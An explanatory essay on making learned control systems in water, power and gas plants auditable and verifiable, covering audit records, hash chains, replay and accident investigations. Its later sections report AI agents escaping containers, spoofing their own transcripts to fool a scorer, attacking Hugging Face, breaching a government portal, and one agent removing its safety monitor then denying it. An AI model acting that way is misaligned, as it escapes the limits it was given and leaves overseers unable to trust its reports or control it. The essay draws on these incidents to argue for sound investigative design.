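# Auditability and verifiability as design requirements for autonomous systems in critical infrastructure

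## Learned control in essential services

Power grids, waterworks, railways and telephone networks run largely on automatic control, in which instruments take measurements, computers work out a response, and motors, valves and switches carry it out. Some of these services now do part of the computation with a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Designers can require such a system to be auditable and verifiable. Auditability concerns what an outsider can find out about the system's behaviour afterwards, and verifiability concerns what someone can establish about it in advance.

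Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would endanger lives or interrupt essential services such as power, water, transport and communications. Legal lists are broader, and Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, count eleven sectors in the European Union's 2022 directive on the subject, including banking, finance and public administration, where they see only limited use of autonomous machines. Failures in physical services can do more harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note in *Load-Bearing* that a failed model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may leave people without power or water.

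Physical services run on operational technology, the hardware and software that sense and control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives guidance on AI in such equipment. The agencies reserve the word "safety" for freedom from physical harm, and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An intruder who takes over a pump controller immediately causes a security failure, which becomes a safety failure if the tank then overflows or runs dry.

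### The control loop

Automatic control repeats a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. At a water tank, a gauge measures the level, a controller calculates how hard the pump should run, and the pump's motor follows the command. The level changes, and the gauge measures it again. Because each action alters the next measurement, an error in a control loop can affect later steps, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph is unaffected when it labels the next. A pump that runs slightly too hard at every step can fill a tank to the brim, although a sound controller will detect the rise and correct for it.

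Engineers distinguish the control function from the safety function. A control function continuously keeps the process where the operator wants it, and people judge it by cost and quality. A safety function brings the process to a safe state when something has gone wrong. A simple example is a float switch near the rim of a tank, which cuts power to the pump when the level gets too high, whatever the controller commands. A safety function may sit idle for years, so people judge it by the probability that it will work when needed. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, is based on the principle that such a system must either work correctly or fail in a predictable, safe way.

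Control functions and safety functions are easy to confuse when the controller has a safety goal. If engineers train a neural network to save electricity and keep a tank from overflowing, the network still performs a control function, because nothing independent of it takes over when it errs.

A controller's operational design domain is a statement of the conditions under which its owner intends to run it. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers conditions such as road type, weather and speed. For a waterworks it would cover the range of demand, the quality of the incoming water and which pumps and sensors are working. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a related idea in its example of plant monitoring systems that someone watches for changes outside "verified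 regions of validity". Such a region covers the conditions in which someone has checked the system, and an owner can easily declare an operational design domain wider than that evidence supports. Neither is the same as the range of conditions in the training data, which may leave out some that the owner fully expects to meet.

### What learning changes

Pump control has a long history without learning, so it is a useful comparison for learned control. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), the controller solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the pump flows with the lowest electricity cost. Flows have upper limits and tank levels have upper and lower limits, all of which must hold for every sequence of demand disturbances in a stated set over a fixed horizon. This problem is intractable to solve directly, so the method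 uses a reformulated version. The limits still appear in the controller as inequalities, so an engineer can identify them and change one by changing a number.

Designers usually build a learned controller's limits into its training as penalties. Islam, Yao and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, trained a network on D-Town, a standard simulated water system with 11 pumps and 7 tanks. Its reward was a weighted sum of a cost score and a safety score, which fell when a tank left the band between 20% and 80% of its range. Such a penalty discourages violations but doesn't forbid them. Over a simulated week, the network alone kept the tanks inside the band 76% of the time. When the researchers added a supervisor built from explicit rules that could override the network, the figure rose to 85%, and average cost rose by about 30%.

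Learned controllers are not necessarily less safe than conventional ones. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) studied gates that regulate the water level of a Danish fjord. In its simulations, the learned controllers kept the level inside the required range of 0 to 0.25 metres in all three scenarios, and at least 3.5 centimetres from either limit. The baseline controller left the range for hours in every scenario, and for more than a third of the time in the most common one, though never by more than 2 centimetres. Safety was again a penalty, weighted far more heavily than the others. These results give an owner evidence about only the three simulated scenarios, and the trained controller contains no written limit that an inspector could check for other scenarios.

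A network's behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of weights, and an investigator can learn very little from reading them. CISA and its partners list this lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors hard to diagnose and systems hard to audit. They also list model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a plant starts to produce data unlike the training data. A new intake pipe or a change of process can cause it. Islam and colleagues also note that even a small change in the safety requirement, such as a different seasonal level for a tank, can require retraining the whole network.

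### Where learned models sit today

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from machinery at level 0 to business offices at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners used the model to map where AI is or could be used. The table below condenses their version and adds a last column showing what each level would contain at a waterworks.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | At a waterworks |
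|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Level gauge, pump motor |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state | The controller that drives the pump |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Control-room display |
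| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, systems that manage production | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | Archive of levels and flows |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of exported plant data | Budgeting, billing |

By the agencies' account, predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3, and large language models, which produce text, are typical of levels 4 and 5. Most of the uses in the table end with a person reading an alert or a recommendation. Level 1 is the main exception, and the models there are small ones with narrow jobs. (The agencies also set out what operators should do about all this, from logging to fallback procedures.)

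At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned agents directly control the removal of acid gases, which are corrosive, from raw natural gas. The supplier, Yokogawa (2025), used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. It trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. The agents work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Yokogawa initially reported cuts of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and of amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The company also says this kind of AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", a claim that nobody can check until that extent is specified.

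The drinking water plant in Drayton Valley, a small town in Alberta, uses a learned agent to adjust the dose of coagulant, a chemical that clumps fine particles together so that filters can catch them. The agent changes the setpoint, the target that the existing equipment follows, "within operator managed guardrails", according to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* puts the saving in chemicals at 13%. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that the supplier's RLTune product starts from a year or two of plant records, keeps adapting in service, and can adjust pumps and blowers as well as dosing. Operators can take manual control at any time. The company's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, told WaterWorld that they might need to because they know, for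 example, that a big football game will push up the load, while the agent lacks that information. In such a case, every sensor can show a normal reading even though the plant is about to leave the conditions its controller was built for.

Grid operators have mostly kept learned models in an advisory role. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. Even so, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings at two US power companies of $20 million from optimising dispatch (choosing which generators to run) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting.

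The boundary between advising and controlling depends on what people do with the output. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that act but can be overridden by a person from systems that cannot act until a person approves. Drayton Valley's system is of the first kind. A control room where staff approve recommendations is formally of the second kind, but if they accept every one within seconds, the model effectively controls the plant. An investigator would then want to know what the model recommended and what the operator saw, and many companies could not say. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not determine afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why.

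### Three questions about one water tank

A system is auditable if an independent investigator can use retained evidence to answer stated questions about what it did and why. A system is verifiable against a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do) if someone can prove that a model of the system meets the specification for every input in a stated set. The aim is to establish whether a forbidden outcome can happen at all. Monitoring means checking during operation whether a stated condition holds, so that problems can be detected as they occur. Owners who want to put a system into service combine the findings from all three in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is, for example, acceptably safe.

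A small tank makes the three easy to compare. Its level must stay between 1 and 9 metres. In each ten-minute step the pump adds *u*, between 0 and 0.4 metres, and demand removes *d*, between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. If *h* is the level, then

*h*(next) = *h*(now) + *u* − *d*.

A neural network chooses *u* from the measured level and a forecast of demand. It is used to save energy. Steady pumping wastes less energy in the pipes than short bursts do, and the forecast helps the network pump steadily. Its weights stay fixed after training. Real systems are larger, but the task is realistic. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) gave researchers a simulator of a real water distribution facility and demonstrations of how people ran it.

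The tank's level can rise by at most 0.3 metres in a step, when the pump is at full power and demand is at its lowest, and fall by at most 0.3 metres, when the pump is off and demand is at its highest. So when the level is between 1.3 and 8.7 metres, no single choice by the network can break a limit within the next step. However, a series of bad choices starting from 5 metres can take the tank past a limit in as little as fourteen steps, or two hours and twenty minutes.

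A safe choice always exists. At 9 metres the controller can switch the pump off, and the level falls by at least 0.1 metres. At 1 metre it can run the pump at full power, and the level rises by at least 0.1 metres. The specification is achievable if demand stays in its range, the pump delivers what the network commands and the gauge reads correctly. These conditions define the tank's operational design domain. If a burst main draws 0.5 metres per step, the level falls even with the pump at full power, and no controller could hold it for long.

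Suppose the morning shift finds the tank at 0.8 metres. An auditor would ask what level and forecast the network received overnight, which version of the network was running, and what value of *u* it output at each step. A verifier would have asked, before anyone installed the network, whether any permitted combination of level, forecast and demand could lead below 1 metre. A monitor would have compared the measured level with the limit every ten minutes and raised an alarm. All three depend on the gauge. If it had stuck at 5 metres, the alarm would not have sounded and the log would show a half-full tank all night. Even a correct proof would not have applied if it assumed a working gauge.

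## What makes a system auditable after an incident

Whether a system is auditable depends on what an investigator wants to know. A water company's archive may be good enough to establish how much electricity a pump used last year, yet useless for finding out why a tank ran low last night. Designers therefore need a list of questions before they can decide what evidence to keep. For a learned controller, six questions cover most incidents:

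1. What happened, and in what order?
2. Which component acted, and which version of it?
3. What inputs did it receive?
4. Was the system inside its operational design domain?
5. Did a person or a guard intervene? (A guard is a simpler component that checks a learned component's output and can replace it with a safe action.)
6. Which assumption failed?

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter list of questions for safety-critical industries: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. Most of the six questions are parts of the second one, why it happened.

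Suppose the tank that the morning shift found at 0.8 metres had stood at 5 metres at 03:40, when the demand forecast stopped arriving and the software filled the gap with zeros. Because the forecast then showed no demand, the network left the pump off for fourteen steps. The town drew 0.3 metres in each step, and the level reached 0.8 metres at 06:00. Every condition in the tank's design domain held, but nobody had written down the assumption that failed, which was that the forecast was genuine.

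### Logs, transparency, explanations and accountability

Logging means recording data as a system runs. A plant archive that stores the tank's level every minute is a log, and would show the level falling from 03:40. But if the archive left out the pump commands, an investigator could not tell whether the network had kept the pump off or the pump had failed to start.

Transparency is a broader idea than auditability. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of what became IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest, relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. By that definition, auditability is transparency towards investigators. In the everyday sense of openness, however, a system can be transparent without being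 auditable. A supplier might publish the network's weights and all its training data, so that anyone could calculate its output for any input, but those files would not explain the low tank if nobody had kept that night's inputs.

In the same draft, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. A neural network can be auditable without being explainable. The record may show that the network received a forecast of zero and left the pump off, even if nobody can trace how the weights produced that result. Conversely, a screen that gives operators a plain reason for every pump change without storing anything makes the controller easier to understand but no easier to audit.

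Accountability means that somebody must answer for the outcome. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in great detail but assigns no legal blame, so an accident can be fully audited while accountability is left to the courts. People can also be blamed without an audit. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they only partly controlled. A water company might discipline its night operator for the low tank because hers was the only name in the log.

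### The contents of an audit record

An audit record is the data a company keeps so that someone can reconstruct a past decision. The table shows what the tank's record might contain for 03:50, one step after the trouble began.

| Field | Entry at 03:50 | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 20,451; 03:50:00 on both clocks | Puts events in order and exposes missing entries |
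| Source data | Gauge 4.70 m; forecast issued 0.30 m | Shows what the instruments and the forecasting service supplied |
| Inputs as received | Level 4.70 m; forecast 0.00 m | Shows what the network worked from |
| Model hash | 9f2c… | Identifies the exact weights |
| Configuration hash | 41be… | Identifies the limits, scaling and rules for filling gaps |
| Output | *u* = 0.00 m | Shows what the network chose |
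| Monitor verdict | Level within 1–9 m: pass | Shows which checks ran and what they found |
| Override | None | Separates the network's choice from anyone else's |
| Command and response | 0.00 m sent; 0.00 m delivered | Separates a bad command from a faulty pump |

Inputs need two rows because software between the instruments and the model rescales values, averages them and fills gaps. An investigator who saw only the forecasting service's archive would find nothing wrong with the forecast of 0.30 metres. The record should also include measurements that the model never uses. If the gauge had stuck at 5 metres, all the network's inputs might look normal, but a flow meter on the outlet would show water leaving while the pump was off, which is inconsistent with a constant level.

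A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, whereas an engineer can easily label two different files "version 2.1". The configuration needs its own hash because people can change a system's behaviour without changing the network. In this example, the rule that replaced a missing forecast with zero was in the configuration. A hash only identifies a file, so the company must also keep the file if anyone is to run the model again. A controller that keeps learning in service, as RLCore's product does, needs a new hash and a saved copy after every update.

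A system's logs should record commands and results in separate fields. The draft standard for robot recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) has one field for the position demanded of a motor and another for the position reached. If a guard can override the network, the logs should also record both the network's choice and the command that replaced it. If they contain only the final command, an investigator may credit the network with a safe decision it did not make.

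A system's log should record the checks that its monitor passes as well as those it flags, since a log of alarms alone looks the same on a safe night as on a night when the monitor was off. The log should also record how people respond to alarms. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the AI company OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on computers. On-call staff decided that the test under way did not need to stop. About two weeks later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If only the alert were on file, an investigator could not tell whether staff had considered it or nobody had read it.

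Clocks on different devices drift apart. At the tank, a ten-minute error would pair each pump decision with the level it produced, so effects would look like causes. In the draft from Winfield and colleagues, the recorder stores the robot's time alongside its own in case the two differ.

### How much to keep

Recording fifty 8-byte channels 100 times a second produces 40,000 bytes a second, which is about 3.5 GB a day or 1.3 TB a year before compression. Fast machinery such as a turbine may need that sampling rate. The tank's controller acts once every ten minutes, and recording the same fifty channels once per decision produces about 58 kB a day, or 21 MB a year.

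An event-triggered recorder saves space by keeping only a short window around a trigger, such as a car's sudden deceleration. Thirty seconds of the fast stream would take 1.2 MB. Such a recorder works well for collisions but badly for slow failures. The tank's level first fell below 1 metre at 06:00, so a recorder that saved the hour before the alarm would have kept only the last few of the fourteen decisions and missed the moment when the forecast failed. If the gauge had been stuck, the recorder would have saved nothing.

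Continuous recorders also have limited storage. The device in the recorder draft holds a fixed number of records and then overwrites the oldest. A 64 GB card would hold about eighteen days of the fast stream, so if somebody discovered an incident in the fourth week after it happened, those records would already be overwritten. A utility could keep everything for a few months, a thinned version for years, and a permanent copy of the data around each alarm or override.

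Old data that seemed ordinary can turn out to matter. The Next Web reports that the AI company Anthropic found break-ins by its own models when it audited 141,006 past test runs, after OpenAI's first incident became public. Automated detection had not caught them, so a recorder triggered only by a detector would have missed them too.

### Making tampering visible

A company whose tank has flooded a street has a motive to alter the record, and so does an intruder who caused the flood. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

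1. The recorder starts from a fixed value, *c*₀.
2. When it writes the first entry, *e*₁, it joins *c*₀ and *e*₁ end to end, computes *c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀ ‖ *e*₁) and stores *c*₁ beside the entry.
3. It treats every later entry in the same way, so that *c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ). Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, who keeps it.
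5. After an incident, an investigator recomputes the chain from the entries and compares the results with the outside copies.

Suppose someone at the company changes the forecast in the 03:50 entry from 0.00 to 0.30 to hide the configuration error. The stored hash for 03:50 will no longer match the entry. The forger can recompute that hash and every later one to make the log consistent again, but the new hash for 04:00 will differ from the one the regulator received at 04:00. Without step 4, a hash chain gives little protection against somebody who controls the whole log.

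With the outside copies, the chain proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the regulator received the matching hash. The forger can still rewrite entries made after the last copy, up to an hour of data in this design. The chain exposes deletions but cannot restore the deleted entries or reveal events that the recorder never logged.

The chain also does not prove that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a gauge were stuck, the chain would preserve its false readings, and only independent evidence could show that they were wrong.

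The recorder draft specifies only a non-cryptographic checksum on each record. The checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edits a record can compute a new one to match.

### From flight recorders to IEEE 7001

Aviation worked out most of these ideas first. According to Winfield and colleagues, flight recorders were introduced on larger aircraft in 1958. They initially stored the time, navigation data and control positions. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the headings, speeds and altitudes selected on the autopilot.

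The same paper describes data loggers as standard practice in the supervisory control systems of critical infrastructure, but the logs may not be good enough for an investigation. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that too many industrial organisations cannot determine what happened, when or why after an incident. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for such systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but it agrees with what the expert quoted earlier said about utilities and AI.

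*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. The later draft standard makes this recorder strictly passive, with data flowing only from robot to recorder, so that it cannot disturb the robot's operation. The draft acknowledges that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer a user's question.

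IEEE's transparency standard sets cumulative levels for what a system provides to accident investigators. The table condenses the version Winfield and colleagues give for robots and adds a column on what each level would contribute at the tank.

| Level | Requirement | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The morning shift's word that the level was low |
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident | Video of the water going down |
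| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The level and the idle pump, but perhaps not the forecast, which is not a sensor reading |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions | The network's choice to leave the pump off |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Unclear for a neural network |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A chart with the two forecasts side by side |

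Level 4 suits a controller that follows written rules, because the rule it applied is the reason for its decision. A neural network has no such rule to store. A second program could generate a reason, but its output would also need checking and might not match what produced the decision. For a learned controller, the exact inputs and weights are more useful. The condensed levels omit the software version and protection against tampering, so a system could reach level 5 and still leave the second of the six questions unanswered.

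Investigators also need practice with such data. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and the recorder's data.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

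The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds it changed the label to "other", meaning an unknown object, and at 4.2 seconds back to vehicle. The label then alternated several times before it became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Each change discarded her movement history, so the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds it placed her in the car's path. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. An alert sounded at 0.2 seconds. The operator turned the wheel at 0.02 seconds, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

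Investigators could answer all six questions from this record. They knew the order of events to a fraction of a second and identified the software as version 2018.071.3pl. They had the sensor data and the labels derived from it. The car was inside its design domain, since Uber allowed tests on mapped roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night. No automatic emergency braking intervened, because Uber's system switched off Volvo's built-in braking, and the operator intervened too late.

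The software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber also relied on the operator to stay attentive, but in-car video showed that she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

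A level 2 log would have shown that the car detected the woman and did not brake. It would not have contained the changing labels, so investigators could have found that cause only by rerunning the software.

Uber supplied the playback, so the investigators looked for independent evidence. Modules that Volvo had built into the car held between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, which agreed with Uber's data on the car's motion. But the modules did not hold the labels, which did most to explain the software's failure. For those, the investigators relied on Uber, the company they were investigating.

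The operator said she had been using the car's control tablet moments before the crash and that her own phone was in her purse. Data from the tablet showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

Uber's system could also disengage suddenly if it had a problem recording data, so self-driving depended on a working recorder. A waterworks could adopt the same rule by handing the pumps to a conventional controller whenever the recorder fails, since simply stopping them would cause a water shortage.

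### Who selects the evidence

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had video and vehicle data covering all of this, but its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had shown its staff only the footage up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played them the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

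Cruise's logging worked, but disclosure failed, because a company that chooses which evidence to hand over can leave out the answer to the first question on the list. Late disclosure can also do damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

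The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much selection can matter even when a company cooperates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance and answered them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had been taking a hacking skills test, and their operators had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

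OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because the agent had touched the main message board, and METR significantly revised its report. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator with two overlapping records can use this method. At the tank, an investigator would pick pump starts at random from the electricity meter's record and look for each one in the controller's log.

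The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The incident was auditable only on the seven questions in the agreed scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

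### When the system can alter its own record

The network at the tank cannot edit a log. Agents that can run commands on a computer sometimes can, and many of those in the Hugging Face attack tried to. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Some broke out of their containers (the isolated environments they ran in) and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

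METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the recorder received them. Designers can defend against this by recording an action where it takes effect, out of the system's reach. For a pump, that means a power meter on the motor, wired to a separate recorder, in addition to the controller's report of its commands.

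Asking the system is even less reliable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an OpenAI coding agent that removed its own safety monitor on 6 October while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. Whether the agent was deceptive or merely wrong, its statement shows only what it told the programmer. To establish whether the monitor was still there, someone has to compare the code before and after the task. The operator in Tempe also gave a mistaken account, and the investigators treated it as a claim to check against the tablet.

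Records that a third party happens to hold can be especially valuable. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI had not made the episode public, but acknowledged it the day after the researchers published.

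### Cost, privacy and security

Storage cost is a weak objection, since the tank's records take up only 21 MB a year. Other costs are larger, because older controllers may be unable to export their inputs, engineers have to synchronise the clocks, and somebody has to analyse the results. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI computing to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied on AI agents that often made mistakes and ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. A pump controller with fifty numeric channels would be far cheaper to investigate, which is a reason to prefer narrow systems where they can do the job.

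Spending on auditability should depend on the risk. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, Winfield and colleagues choose level 3 transparency for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, a learned controller in an essential service needs a higher level.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty. The recorder draft has optional fields for sound clips and camera images. At a waterworks, a town's total demand reveals little about anyone, but detailed readings from a single house can show when its occupants are at home. Staff also have reasons to worry, since a log of overrides records their decisions, and the camera footage used to establish what the operator in Tempe was doing covered her whole shift at the wheel. Aviation deals with this partly by restricting how such records are used. Winfield and colleagues note that information collected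 in major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals. Such a rule encourages people to record honestly but makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

Security specialists can object that a good audit record also helps attackers. Lee reports that hostile groups have been stealing configuration files and alarm data from industrial sites to learn how the processes work, and an audit record collects both in one place. Encryption and a one-way link to the recorder reduce the risk. The hash chain also helps, because the regulator needs only the hashes and the contents can stay with the company. However, the tank's entries have so few plausible values that someone who obtained the hashes could try every value until one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry prevents this.

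Keeping fewer records also weakens security, because defenders need them too. Dragos found that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and the organisations that buy it probably take more care in other ways, so the records can explain only part of the difference.

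## Reproducing and explaining a past decision

With a good record of the decision, an investigator can rerun the same model on the recorded inputs (replay). She can also change one input to see whether the outcome changes (a counterfactual test), or examine the network to find the computation that produced the output (an internal explanation). Each method suits a different question and requires different evidence.

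| Method | Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Does the recorded model turn the recorded inputs into the recorded output? | Exact inputs, weights and configuration; software versions; type of processor; any random draws |
| Counterfactual test | Would the outcome have changed if one thing had been different? | A model that replays, a value to substitute, and a simulator of the plant |
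| Internal explanation | Which computation in the network led to the output? | The weights and exact inputs, and a method that someone has checked |

The log entry for 03:50 on the night the tank ran low records an output of 0.00. To replay that step, an investigator loads the weights that match the logged hash and enters a level of 4.70 metres and a forecast of zero. If the network outputs 0.28 instead, part of the record is false or missing. An output of 0.00 means the record is consistent, but the forecast may still have been wrong and the decision a bad one.

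### Why the same network can give a different answer

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, the common 64-bit format, with rounding towards minus infinity. Just above 2^53, the numbers that this format can store are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53, and 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0. In the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the same sum comes to 1. A neural network adds up long lists of products in every layer, so it has many opportunities for such differences. (They can also undermine a mathematical proof about the network.)

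Networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many small units and then combine the partial sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced varying outputs from language models to the way servers group requests. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one user's question can depend on how many other people are using the server. The paper found that a more common explanation, that the GPU's units finish in an unpredictable order, is rarely the reason. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical results.

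The company asked a large language model the same question 1,000 times, at a setting where it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one changed word can alter everything after it. But a replay of the tank's controller takes each level from the log, so a rounding difference in one step cannot affect the next.

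The amount of free GPU memory can also affect a model's output. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IsoMoE*, studied software that divides a large model between a GPU and an ordinary processor according to how much GPU memory is free at startup. When an idle program occupied 4 GiB of that memory, the model's output changed on 13 of 16 mathematics problems. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also found that the common explanation was right for a few compressed models, because their software added numbers in whatever order the units finished.

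Random sampling can also make a decision hard to reproduce. Language models often draw the next token at random from a list of likely ones, and some learned controllers choose their actions in a similar way. To replay such a decision, an investigator needs the random draw or the seed that generated it. Without either, she can only calculate how probable the recorded output was.

Rounding differences rarely change a decision. If a model's score is *s*, the threshold for acting is *t* and the rounding error is *δ*, the decision can change only when |*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) tested this on 204,204 decisions by a small language model about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, every decision was the same on all three types of GPU. With a faster, less precise setting, 41 decisions changed on one GPU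 and 39 on another, and only about 38% of the records affected on either GPU were affected on both. Such changes hardly affect an average, but they matter to an investigator examining one of the affected decisions.

The tank's network sets a pumping rate, and a difference of a millionth of a metre would have no practical effect. But if other software switched the pump fully on whenever the network's output reached 0.2, a tiny difference near that value could determine whether the pump ran.

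### The price of exact repetition

The direct remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to produce 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. The slowdown varies a great deal with the workload. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that throughput (tokens processed per second) fell by 24% to 36% in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 74% in tests of vLLM, a similar program.

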